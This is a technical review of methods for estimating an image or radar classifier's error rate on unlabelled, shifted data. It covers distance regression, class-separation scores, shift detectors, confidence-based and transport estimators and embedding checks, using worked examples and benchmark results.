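Regression methods treat a whole dataset as a single data point. They measure how far each of many labelled datasets lies from the training data, fit a line relating distance to accuracy, and use that line to estimate the network's accuracy on the operating data. Hundreds of labelled datasets with the same classes are hard to find, so *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) creates them from a single labelled dataset.

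The researchers made copies of a set of labelled images from the same source as the training data. In each copy, they replaced the backgrounds with a patch of another photograph and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. The objects stayed the same, so the labels were still correct and they could measure the network's accuracy on every copy.

Their measure of distance is the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and the spreads of two sets of embeddings:

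FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a one-dimensional embedding, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

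Suppose three shifted copies have distances of 2, 6 and 10, and the network's accuracy on them is 89%, 78% and 73%. The least-squares line is

accuracy = 92 − 2 × distance.

The training embeddings have an average and standard deviation of 1, and the operating embeddings have an average and standard deviation of 3. The distance is 2² + 2² = 8, so the estimated accuracy is 76% and the estimated error rate is 24%.

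This calculation assumes that real shifts affect accuracy in the same way as artificial ones at the same distance. It does not require the failure rate of any region to stay the same. Among the artificial copies, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91.

Deng and Zheng then tested the line on five real datasets. They also tried a small neural network that received the average embedding and a compressed form of the covariances as well as the distance. These are the resulting error rates, converted from the published accuracies:

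| Training data | Operating data | Observed | Line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | SVHN (house numbers) | 74.5% | 73.7% | 72.5% |
| MNIST digits | USPS (digits) | 35.9% | 49.9% | 35.9% |
| COCO photographs | Pascal | 13.9% | 16.1% | 12.2% |
| COCO photographs | Caltech | 6.6% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| COCO photographs | ImageNet | 11.2% | 16.8% | 8.2% |

The neural network's estimates were within about 4 points of the true error rate every time, and it detected a disastrous drop in performance on digits. However, there were only five datasets, and the photograph classifier had already been trained on ImageNet, so that source wasn't entirely new to it.

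The line predicted three times the true error rate on Caltech. Caltech's images have prominent objects on plain backgrounds, so they are easy to classify but very different from COCO's cluttered scenes, and a distance doesn't show whether a change makes the task easier or harder. The neural network could use the direction of the change, and some of the artificial copies may also have had plain backgrounds. The neural network was more flexible but needed many more copies than the line, which worked with as few as 50.

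A network can also have very different error rates on datasets at almost the same distance. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measured distances for CIFAR-10C, which consists of CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Two of these datasets had Fréchet distances of 223.4 and 224.0, but the same network had error rates of 39% and 53% on them. A line fitted to such data would give both datasets nearly the same estimate, so at least one estimate would be off by about 7 points or more.

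Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their method depends on the artificial changes resembling the real ones. If the operating data contained entirely different classes, the regression would still produce an estimate of accuracy, but the estimate would be wrong. The copies also all have the same mix of classes, so the regression is fitted without any examples in which melanoma is more common.

Later work has tried to make the regression easier to reuse. A line fitted for one network doesn't apply to another, and refitting it for each update takes work. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on records from many networks, where each record pairs a description of a shift with the resulting accuracy. The evaluator can then adapt to a new network in a few steps. This reduces the need for labels, but the adaptation still uses a labelled dataset.

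### Measuring how far apart the classes are

Xie and colleagues measure how clearly the operating embeddings separate into classes, without using the training data. Blur and noise tend to make images of cats and dogs look more alike, so their embeddings move closer together and the network confuses them more often.

The method groups the operating inputs by the class that the network predicts, finds the centre of each group, and measures how far the centres lie from the overall centre. For k classes, the dispersion score is

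S = log [ Σ m(j) × ‖μ(j) − μ‖² / (k − 1) ], summed over the classes,

where m(j) is the number of inputs in group j, μ(j) is that group's centre and μ is the centre of all the inputs. Suppose there are two groups of 50 inputs, and their centres lie 3 units on either side of the overall centre. The sum is 50 × 9 + 50 × 9 = 900, and its natural logarithm is 6.8. If the centres are only 1 unit away, the score is 4.6.

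We can infer from these numbers that the second dataset is probably harder, but not what its error rate is. Doubling every embedding and halving the final layer's weights would raise the score by 1.4 without changing any of the network's answers. The score also grows with the number of inputs, because the formula adds up the group sizes without dividing by their total. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same network and datasets of the same size. Converting the score into an error rate requires fitting a line to labelled datasets, as in distance regression.

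Xie and colleagues support the score with a theoretical bound. For two classes, the error rate of the best possible classifier is at most

2P₁P₂ / (1 + P₁P₂Δ),

where P₁ and P₂ are the class frequencies and Δ measures the distance between the classes. With equally common classes, the bound falls from 50% when Δ is 0 to 25% when Δ is 4. But this bound is about the best possible classifier and the true classes, while the score uses the network's own answers. If a new kind of melanoma lands in the middle of the benign group, the network will call every case benign, and the two groups will remain as far apart as ever.

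On artificially corrupted versions of three image collections, the dispersion score tracked the error rates of three networks more closely than the Fréchet distance did. Its average R² values, the share of the variation in error rates that a straight line explains, were between 0.96 and 0.97, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the Fréchet distance. If the error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points across datasets, an R² of 0.97 would leave a typical gap of 2.6 points between the line and the actual error rate, and an R² of 0.85 would leave a gap of 5.8. Because these figures measure the fit on corruptions of familiar images, they don't show how far off the line would be on data from a new hospital.

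The score still did well with only 50 images of operating data. It also stayed accurate when some classes were 100 times as common as others, although the target there was accuracy on a balanced set, not the error rate on the uneven data. Grouping the embeddings by k-means clusters worked less well than grouping them by the network's predicted classes, especially when there were many classes. The researchers were surprised to find almost no relation between the error rate and how tightly each group clustered around its own centre.

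More recent studies treat ranking as a separate task. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) distinguishes between estimating one model's accuracy on several datasets and choosing the best of several models for one dataset. Its measures penalise a model that is confident but predicts only a few of the classes. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models after they are moved from one hospital to another, and reports a rank correlation of up to 0.943 with their true order. With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means that two adjacent models are swapped. Such a ranking can help a hospital choose between the models, but it doesn't give their error rates, which could run from 5% to 10% or from 25% to 50% in the same order.

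In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) score a network by making ten altered copies of each input and counting how many receive the most common answer. A network whose answers change easily is likely to generalise poorly. In tests on more than 3,000 image and language models, this score predicted performance better than the alternatives in almost every comparison.

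Ng and colleagues also fit a line to convert the score into an accuracy, using other models' results on the same target dataset. This requires labels for that dataset, so the method suits an organisation that has labelled one set of images and wants to screen new models on it, but not a clinic whose images have no labels. A network that gives the same wrong answer to all ten copies still gets a perfect score.

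### Combining a shift detector with known accuracies

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues borrow the event tree from nuclear and aerospace safety, where engineers use it to multiply out the probabilities of a chain of events. Their simplest tree has two branches, one for ordinary inputs and one for shifted inputs. If s is the share of shifted inputs, then

error rate = (1 − s) × (error rate on ordinary inputs) + s × (error rate on shifted inputs).

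The method uses labelled data to measure the network's error rates on ordinary and shifted inputs. It uses a shift detector to estimate s, the fraction of operating data that is shifted, and corrects for the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector flags 80% of shifted inputs, 10% of ordinary inputs, and 31% of the operating data. Then 0.80s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.31, which gives s = 0.30. If the network is wrong on 7% of ordinary inputs and 75% of shifted ones, its estimated error rate is 0.70 × 7% + 0.30 × 75% = 27.4%.

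The correction uses the same algebra as the label-shift correction, so it also magnifies small errors when the two rates are close. In simulations, the estimate of s was usually within 10 points of the true value when the detector's balanced accuracy was above about 75%.

This method can use embeddings but doesn't have to. One of the six detectors the researchers tried measures the distance from an input's embedding to the nearest training embedding. It was the best on two of the five datasets, wildlife photographs and images of polyps from colonoscopies. The other five detectors use the network's output, its gradients or a separate model of the images.

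The method also assumes that every shift does about the same amount of damage. The error rates on the five datasets show when this is reasonable:

| Dataset | Images from the original source | Images from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | 7% | 73–76% |
| CCT (wildlife cameras) | 13% | 69% |
| Office-31 (objects, different cameras) | 57% | 95% |
| Office-Home (objects, different styles) | 61% | 70–89% |
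| Polyps (different hospitals) | 10% | 26%, 29% and 67% |

Labels from one new source would have estimated the error rate at the others well for NICO++, CCT and Office-31, but not for polyps. If developers measured the error rate at the polyp source where it is 29%, then deployed the network at the one where it is 67%, their estimate would be 38 points too low, even with a perfect detector.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated streams of data with different amounts of shift. Their estimates were often at least ten times as accurate as the naive one when shifts were common, but usually no better when shifts were rare. The typical estimation error is 1 to 10 percentage points according to the abstract, but the conclusion has average margins "ranging upwards of 0.1", or 10 points.

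Those margins are hard to compare with other methods' results. The researchers averaged many of their results over batches of 1 to 64 images. For the larger batches, they estimated the share of batches with acceptable accuracy, not the share of images the network got wrong. Each simulated batch also contained either only shifted images or only ordinary ones. When they mixed the two in a batch, the errors were much larger, and checking images one at a time worked better.

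The researchers suggest replacing the two branches with several, one for each range of detector scores. If the detector is based on distances between embeddings, each range would be a region of embedding space with its own measured error rate. The method would then resemble an embedding map, except that its labelled data would include shifted images.

### Labelled data and unknown inputs

| Method | Labelled data | Can it report "unknown"? |
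|---|---|---|
| Neighbours or clusters | One test set | Yes, with a distance cut-off |
| Classifier weights | One test set | No, but easy separation of the two sets is a warning |
| Slice weights | One test set | Yes, for combinations of slices that the test set lacks |
| Distance regression | One test set, turned into many shifted copies | No |
| Class separation | Many labelled datasets or shifted copies | No |
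| Detector and event tree | One ordinary set and at least one shifted set | No, it assigns shifted inputs a known error rate |

Deng and Zheng suggest adding an out-of-distribution detector to reject inputs that the regression can't handle. The rejected share would then play the same role as the tree's unknown share. But removing those inputs would make the rest of the batch look closer to the training data, so the predicted error rate would fall. To keep the comparison fair, developers would have to apply the same detector to every shifted copy before fitting the line.

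## Do embeddings predict error better than the network's own confidence?

Embeddings can improve an error estimate based on the network's confidence scores, mainly by identifying inputs unlike the training data. It is much less clear that they could replace the scores, because the main benchmarks include no estimator that relies on embeddings alone. Methods that use only the network's outputs are simpler, and some work well.

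### Estimates from confidence scores

The simplest method treats each confidence score as the probability that the answer is right. If the scores average 90%, the estimated error rate is 10%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, though, so this estimate is usually too low.

Temperature scaling corrects some of the overconfidence. A network converts its raw scores for the classes, called logits, into probabilities. Dividing every logit by the same number T, where T is above 1, makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the labelled test set. Many such corrections stop working when the data shift, according to *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*.

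Here is an invented example with ten test inputs and ten operating inputs:

| | Confidence scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.64, 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Operating | 0.99, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.63, 0.63, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.80 |

The network was wrong on two of the test inputs, those with scores of 0.90 and 0.54, so its test error rate is 20%. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 20% for the operating data, but it would have given 15% for the test data, which is 5 points too low.

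In 2021, Guillory and colleagues suggested using the change in average confidence instead. Confidence fell by 5 points between the two sets, so this method adds 5 points to the test error rate, for an estimate of 25%. It assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, counts low confidence scores instead of averaging all the scores. It sets a threshold so that the share of test inputs scoring below it equals the test error rate. Here, two of the ten test inputs must fall below the threshold, so any value between 0.64 and 0.75 works. Four of the ten operating inputs fall below it, so the estimated error rate is 40%.

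The inputs below the threshold aren't necessarily the ones the network got wrong. In the test set, the threshold misses the error at 0.90 and counts the correct answer at 0.64 as an error. These two mistakes cancel, and ATC relies on such mistakes still canceling after a shift.

Reweighting also works with confidence scores, using confidence bands in place of the tree's leaves. With the bands divided at 0.70, the network failed on one of the two test inputs in the low band (50%) and one of the eight in the high band (12.5%). In the operating data, 40% of inputs fall in the low band, so the estimated error rate is 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 12.5%, or 27.5%.

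If the failure rate in each band stayed the same, the true error rate would be 27.5% and ATC's estimate would be 12.5 points too high. Yet ATC was more accurate than reweighting by confidence on most of the datasets that Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. A likely reason is that failure rates rise even among answers with the same confidence. ATC treats every answer below the threshold as wrong, so its estimate rises more when confidence drops, which partly makes up for the higher failure rates.

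### Using the expected mix of classes

A network that suddenly gives one answer much more often than before may be making more mistakes. Lu and colleagues use this clue by assuming that each class is as common in the operating data as in the test set.

Suppose the ten operating inputs are lesions, and half of the test lesions were melanomas. The network answers "melanoma" for two lesions, with scores of 0.99 and 0.96, and "benign" for the other eight. The method labels five lesions "melanoma" and five "benign", choosing the labels to which the network gives the highest average probability. The estimated error rate is 1 minus that average.

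Three of the "benign" answers must be relabeled "melanoma", and choosing the three with the lowest confidence gives the smallest total. They add 0.62, 0.62 and 0.63. The other seven lesions keep the network's answer and together add 0.87. The total for the ten lesions is 2.74, so the estimated error rate is 27.4%.

Lu and colleagues' method, confidence optimal transport, uses the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Average confidence is the same calculation with the network's own answers as the labels. Those labels always require the least movement, so the transport method's error estimate can never be lower than the one from average confidence. Leest and colleagues tested a different transport method, which pairs input records instead of outputs.

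If the mix of classes is unchanged, the network must have missed at least three of the five melanomas, and its error rate is at least 30%. The transport estimate of 27.4% is below that minimum. Lu and colleagues prove only that the estimate is at least half the minimum, so users who trust that the mix is unchanged should use the higher of the two figures.

A second version uses a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of test inputs with a higher cost equals the test error rate, then estimates the operating error rate as the share of operating inputs above that threshold. Counting inputs instead of averaging their costs keeps a few very high costs from dominating the estimate.

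### Agreement between networks

Another approach is to train a second network on the same data from a different random start, and use the share of inputs on which the two disagree as the estimated error rate. If they disagree on 3 of 10 images, the estimate is 30%. The method misses every error that both networks make in the same way, a serious weakness when they share training data and design.

Baek and colleagues (2022) trained dozens of networks, then fit a regression between agreement and accuracy. A developer might be able to do this, but a hospital that has bought one finished network can't.

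### The case for and against embeddings

One argument for embeddings is that they keep detail the final layer discards. Another is that confidence can rise as an input moves away from familiar data. Suppose a two-class network adds up the weighted entries of an embedding and gets 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. Doubling every entry raises the total to 4 and the confidence to 98%, even if no test image had an embedding nearly that large.

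Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, distinguish two sources of error. Some inputs are hard because the classes overlap, and low confidence tends to identify these. Others are unlike anything in the training data, and the network may still be confident about them. Distance from the training data in embedding space is a more direct sign of these unfamiliar inputs than confidence is.

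The confidence score is a summary of the embedding, computed with weights fitted to the whole training set, so the embedding contains at least as much information about errors. But a method that tries to use all of the embedding may add more noise than information. ATC learns only one threshold from the labelled test set, whereas a tree that searches thousands of dimensions will find some patterns by chance.

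### Correlation and estimation error

Studies score error estimates by their correlation with the true error rates or by their average distance from them, and the two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose a network's true error rates on five datasets are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A method that estimates 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% has a perfect correlation with the true rates but is off by 24 percentage points on average. Another method that estimates 13%, 18%, 33%, 36% and 52% has a slightly lower correlation but is off by only 2.8 points on average.

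A high correlation is enough to decide which of several hospitals to investigate first. But turning the first method's output into an error rate would require multiplying it by five, and nobody could know that factor without labels from shifted data. The class-separation score in the previous section has the same limitation. So does ProjNorm, which Lu and colleagues could compare with their own method only by correlation, because it doesn't produce an error rate. The benchmarks below all measure estimation error in percentage points.

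### Output-based methods on the same datasets

Lu and colleagues compared these methods on eleven image and text benchmarks. They trained one network design for each dataset, three times from different random starts, and applied temperature scaling. These are some of the average estimation errors:

| Operating data | Average confidence | Change in confidence | ATC | Disagreement | Transport | Transport with threshold |
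|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 9.1 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, other sources | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 31.4 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The methods did worst on Nonliving-26, where each class contains kinds of object that were missing from the training data. ATC sometimes estimated an error rate of about 10% there when the network was wrong on nearly everything. Transport with a threshold did best on most datasets, but it overestimated the error rate on the online comments, where the mix of classes changed. The simple change in confidence was much more accurate there.

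Li and colleagues tested 197 shifts across three image-classification tasks. In one task, they trained a network on HAM10000 and tested it on seven skin-lesion datasets from other institutions. The other two tasks used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with some classes made rare in training. The average estimation error was 10.4 points for the change in confidence, 7.3 for temperature scaling and 4.4 for ATC.

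They also fitted separate corrections for each class the network predicts. A network trained on uneven data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single correction can hide this because the two errors offset each other. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points, and adding separate temperatures reduced it to 2.9.

These figures are for overall accuracy, and the estimates for individual classes were much worse. A combination of several confidence-based methods was off by 3.1 points for accuracy but by 15.8 for sensitivity, the share of each class's examples that the network classifies correctly.

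### Adding an embedding check

Roschewitz and Glocker ran the most useful test of whether embeddings add anything to confidence. They kept ATC's confidence threshold but counted an answer as right only if its embedding was also close to the training data. They measured closeness as the average distance to the 25 nearest training embeddings, and set the cut-off so that 99% of held-out inputs from the original source fell within it. In a refined version, each class had its own cut-off.

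Like the tree's cautious estimate, this check counts unfamiliar inputs as failures, but it takes no account of where the network failed in testing.

The study covered 13 classification tasks, with between 18 and 259 networks for each. The table gives average estimation errors for some of the datasets, and the last row is the unweighted average over all 15 datasets in the published results.

| Operating data | Change in confidence | ATC | Transport | ATC with embedding check |
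|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet sketches | 19.3 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 24.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 14.5 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 7.6 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| MNIST digits to house numbers | 61.4 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 55.4 | 46.0 | 12.6 | 26.2 |
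| Average of 15 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

The embedding check improved ATC on 14 of the 15 datasets. For corrupted photographs the gain was only 0.1 points, because ATC was already accurate. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the two largest shifts, from handwritten digits to house numbers and from photographs to other kinds of picture. Excluding those two shifts, the check reduced the average error from 9.0 to 7.1 points.

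Adding the check can only raise the estimated error rate, and confidence-based estimates are usually too low, so almost any upward correction would probably improve them somewhat. But the check raised the estimate a lot for the house numbers and very little for the corrupted photographs, which suggests that embedding distance indicates where confidence is unreliable.

The check made the estimate worse for the wildlife cameras. Roschewitz and Glocker think the cut-off was badly chosen because the labelled data lacked some of the 182 animal classes. They also warn that the check can reject too many inputs after a very large shift, as with the paintings and cartoons. Transport, which doesn't use embeddings, had half the error on those images.

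The check also improved estimates based on disagreement between two networks, by a median of 13%. Roschewitz and Glocker write that their confidence-based estimates were systematically better than the disagreement-based ones, but their results include exceptions on three of 12 datasets. On the tissue slides, for example, the disagreement-based estimate was off by 3.6 points and the ATC estimate by 4.7, both with the check applied.

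Small differences between methods may not carry over to other networks. On the same tissue-slide benchmark, transport was off by 3.1 points in this study and by 7.3 in Lu and colleagues' study. That 4.2-point gap is larger than the gap between most of the methods within either study. The choice of dataset matters even more, since ATC was off by between 1.2 and 49.5 points depending on the dataset.

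### Radar in changing seas

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested these estimates as conditions changed over almost three days. A coastal radar in Yantai, China, made 71 hourly recordings of buoys and passing cargo ships. The detector has to distinguish their echoes from clutter, which here means reflections from waves that change with the sea. The researchers also added simulated targets to the recordings.

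They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each one on the other 70. This gave 560 pairs of estimated and observed error rates. The simplest task was to tell targets from clutter, and the hardest had five classes:

| Classes | Average confidence | Change in confidence | ATC | Transport | Transport with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
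| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

To get these figures, Zang and colleagues grouped the 560 results by the true error rate, averaged the estimation errors within each group, and then averaged the groups. If the detector rarely did badly, this method gives more weight to the conditions in which it did than an ordinary average would, so the estimate for a typical hour may have been much closer to the true error rate. But an operator most needs a warning in bad conditions, and the confidence-based methods greatly underestimated the error rate in them.

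The reason seems to be that the detectors remained confident while one kind of answer became too common. Average confidence doesn't account for the mix of answers, and its error grew as that mix moved further from the true one. The transport estimate's error showed no such trend and mostly stayed below 10 points.

Zang and colleagues present their two transport estimators as new, but the formulas match those of Lu and colleagues. The study is therefore best read as a separate test of an existing method in a new field. Its result is strong, but it depends on the assumption that the mix of classes stays about the same. That may be reasonable for an hourly comparison with fixed buoys in view, but in many uses the radar operator is trying to find out how many targets there are.

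Transport can also miss errors that cancel out. If a detector misses 100 targets and raises 100 false alarms, its mix of answers still looks right. Zang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing cases where the error rate rises while the mix of classes stays fixed.

### The missing comparison

The radar study doesn't test any embedding-based method, and neither do Li and colleagues. Roschewitz and Glocker use embeddings only to correct other estimates, and they leave out regression on distance because it needs labelled data from shifted conditions. *ALSA* (2025) uses logits, which lie between the embedding and the confidence score, and compares its method with average confidence, ATC and transport, among others. The only evidence for the embedding map is the claim in O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 abstract that it performed best on average.

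Separate studies hint that embeddings alone can sometimes predict error well. For networks trained on MNIST digits and tested on house numbers, Deng and Zheng's line based on embedding distance was off by 0.8 points. In Roschewitz and Glocker's tests of the same shift, ATC was off by 49.5 points and transport by 15.2. But Deng and Zheng reported results for one network, while Roschewitz and Glocker averaged over 30. Deng and Zheng's line was also far off on another set of digits.

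A fair comparison would use the same networks, test sets and operating data for both kinds of method. The most informative version would compute the same reweighting sum twice, once with the leaves of a tree and once with bands of confidence, so that any difference would come from the regions. Reweighting by confidence bands was off by 28.8 points on Nonliving-26 and 32.0 points in the two-class radar task, almost as bad as average confidence. If leaves did much better, this would be good evidence that failure rates are more stable in regions of embedding space than at a given level of confidence.

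Estimates based on embeddings and those based on confidence scores both depend on the network being tested. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that evidence from that network alone becomes less reliable as the data shift, and adds guidance from a separate, more general model. The criticism applies to embeddings as much as to confidence scores, since a misleading shortcut learned by the network can affect both.

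## Under which kinds of shift do the estimates break down?

When inputs look very different from the test set, many of them land outside the tested regions, and the rise in the unknown share is a warning that the embedding map may be failing. But the network may also give unfamiliar inputs embeddings inside the tested regions, or start to fail more often within those regions. In either case, the unknown share can stay low while the estimated error rate is far below the true one.

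### Night images and low resolution

A change in lighting or resolution can move many dimensions of the embedding at once and push images outside the tested regions. This happened when O'Brien and colleagues tested animal classifiers on a mix of day and night photographs, and most of the warning came from the unknown share.

For AlexNet, however, the estimate was too low even with every unknown image counted as a failure, so the network must also have failed more often than predicted inside the tested regions. One possible reason is that AlexNet sets negative values to zero just before its final layer. A dark image that triggers only weak responses would have many values near zero. At each comparison it would take the branch for low values, which some test images with values of zero had probably also taken, so it could easily end up inside a tested region.

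For gradual shifts, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) uses optimal transport to pair each batch of unlabelled inputs with the batch before it, then chains the pairings back to the labelled test set. The researchers prove that this works for a general class of gradual shifts, and report better results than existing methods on synthetic and real shifts. The method also measures the uncertainty of its estimates, which shows when a few new labels would help. It would suit a camera lens that slowly gets dirty, but not a clinic that replaces its camera overnight, because there would be no intermediate images to link the old ones to the new.

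### Unfamiliar images with familiar embeddings

Feature collapse, in which different inputs receive nearly the same embedding, is harder to detect. Training can encourage it. For example, a network trained to distinguish melanomas from moles does not improve its training accuracy by encoding whether an image shows skin, because every training image does.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a proof for an idealised case. They divide an image x into features that determine its class and features that show what kind of image it is, such as an X-ray or a satellite photograph. They assume that the two sets of features are independent and that training minimises

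I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where z is the embedding, y is the class, I is mutual information and β sets the balance between the two terms. Keeping information about the kind of image increases the first term. It doesn't help to predict the class, since all the training images are of the same kind. The best embedding therefore contains no information about the kind of image.

Real networks don't compress this thoroughly, so Yang and colleagues also ran experiments on 11 datasets, each with one kind of image, such as colon tissue, playing cards or satellite photographs. They trained networks on two-thirds of the classes in each dataset, then tried to detect both images from the remaining classes and foreign images, such as handwritten digits.

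The table shows the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Random guessing would give 95%. The figures are averages over ten datasets for a fine-tuned ResNet50 image network.

| Detector | Foreign images | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Distance in the network's own embedding space | 25.8% | 64.4% |
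| Distance in a general network's embedding space | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| General network first, then the network's own embeddings | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The network's embeddings evidently kept some information about the kind of image, since 25.8% is far better than guessing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show a complete loss of this information. But a hospital could hardly use a check that rejects a quarter of its ordinary images. The embedding map's check may be even weaker, because the distance-based detectors in the table use every dimension, while the map uses at most ten, which the tree chose for their relation to the network's errors.

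The general network is DinoV2, which learned from a wide variety of images and had no further training on these datasets. It would be simple to add to an embedding map, which would then count any image far from the test images in DinoV2's embedding space as unknown. This worked poorly on the eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, because odd images such as a marble countertop made the cut-off too loose. The false alarm rate fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%, although a stricter cut-off reduced it to 27.9%.

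Yang and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a detector called ReAct had a false alarm rate of 41% in distinguishing chest X-rays from colon tissue. The general network reduced this to 0.4%. However, plain confidence scores had a rate of 3.3% without that network, so the example overstates the problem.

New classes are the more serious problem. Using the general network made almost no difference for them, because a photograph of an unfamiliar skin disease still looks like other photographs of skin. A clinic is also much more likely to receive such a photograph than an image of a handwritten digit.

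Embeddings keep some information about classes the network was not trained on, but that information is hard to find without labels. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* trained six networks on 15 classes of photographs, then grouped the embeddings into clusters. The clusters matched the trained classes with scores of 0.71 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. For five kinds of flower that the networks had not trained on, the scores were only 0.04 to 0.26, even in the best layer. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same networks' embeddings of 500 labelled flower images got 67% to 90% of new flower images right.

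Long training can make the collapse worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, a known tendency for the variation within each class to disappear and for the centres of C classes to span only C − 1 dimensions. With two classes, every embedding would lie near one of two points. A decision tree could then recover little from the embeddings beyond the network's answer, and embeddings of a new disease would have to lie near one of those points or between them. In its review of earlier work, the paper also notes that training on a single kind of image causes an especially severe loss of dimensions.

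Developers can try to prevent collapse during training, but a hospital that has bought a finished network can't. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) regularises the embedding space by adding a constraint that keeps different inputs apart. Some unfamiliar inputs landed in areas as dense as those of familiar inputs when the network was trained without the constraint, but the two groups' densities did not overlap once it was added.

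*Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2022) describes the Risk Advisor, which doesn't use the network's embeddings. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the original inputs, the network's outputs and a record of which training inputs the network got wrong. It separates uncertainty due to overlapping classes from uncertainty due to a lack of similar training data. Lahoti and colleagues recommend passing inputs with overlapping classes to a person, and collecting more data where similar examples are missing. However, the ensemble has few mistakes to learn from when the network fits its training images almost perfectly.

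### Misleading cues

A network can also learn to use a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) mentions the well-known case of a network that recognises cows in ordinary pictures but not on beaches, presumably because it had learned to rely on grass.

Suppose 400 test pictures land in a leaf for grassy scenes. The network answers "cow" for all of them, and 392 do show cows, so the leaf's failure rate is 2%. In another country, half of the grassy pictures show sheep. The network still answers "cow" and is wrong half the time, but the embeddings land in the same leaf, so the map still predicts 2%. The unknown share doesn't rise, because grassy scenes are familiar.

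Whether the map fails like this depends on what else is in the embedding. If the embedding also records the animal's shape, the tree can put the eight exceptions in their own leaf, with a high failure rate. That leaf gets more weight as sheep become more common, so the estimate rises as it should. But eight exceptions are few, and some test sets have none. O'Brien found no strongly coloured melanomas in the training images from HAM10000. If the test images were similar, no tree could have learned how the network classifies such melanomas.

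There is little direct evidence on how misleading cues affect embedding maps. In the leaves that the tree flagged for DenseNet on ISIC, the network failed far more often than it had in testing. A misleading cue would cause this, but nobody has traced those errors to colour. A reasonable precaution is to add exceptions to the cue to the test set. Deng and Zheng's technique of replacing the backgrounds of labelled images would be an easy way to make some.

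### Changed class frequencies

When a class becomes more or less common, the estimate can be too high or too low. In the specialist clinic described earlier, where melanoma was more common than in the test set, a two-region map greatly underestimated the share of missed melanomas.

In a screening programme with 10 melanomas per 1,000 lesions, the same map makes the opposite mistake and overestimates missed melanomas, at 4.2% of all lesions instead of the true 0.4%. The problem is hard to see in the overall error rate, which the map estimates at 8.9% when the true rate is 8.3%. The unknown share doesn't reveal it either, since the lesions look the same as before.

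Leest and colleagues tracked their music-streaming model over 12 weeks of real customer records, adding simulated data faults to the real changes in the population. Their estimate corrected for both but missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and the share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. A change in class frequencies could explain the drop, but Leest and colleagues don't establish the cause.

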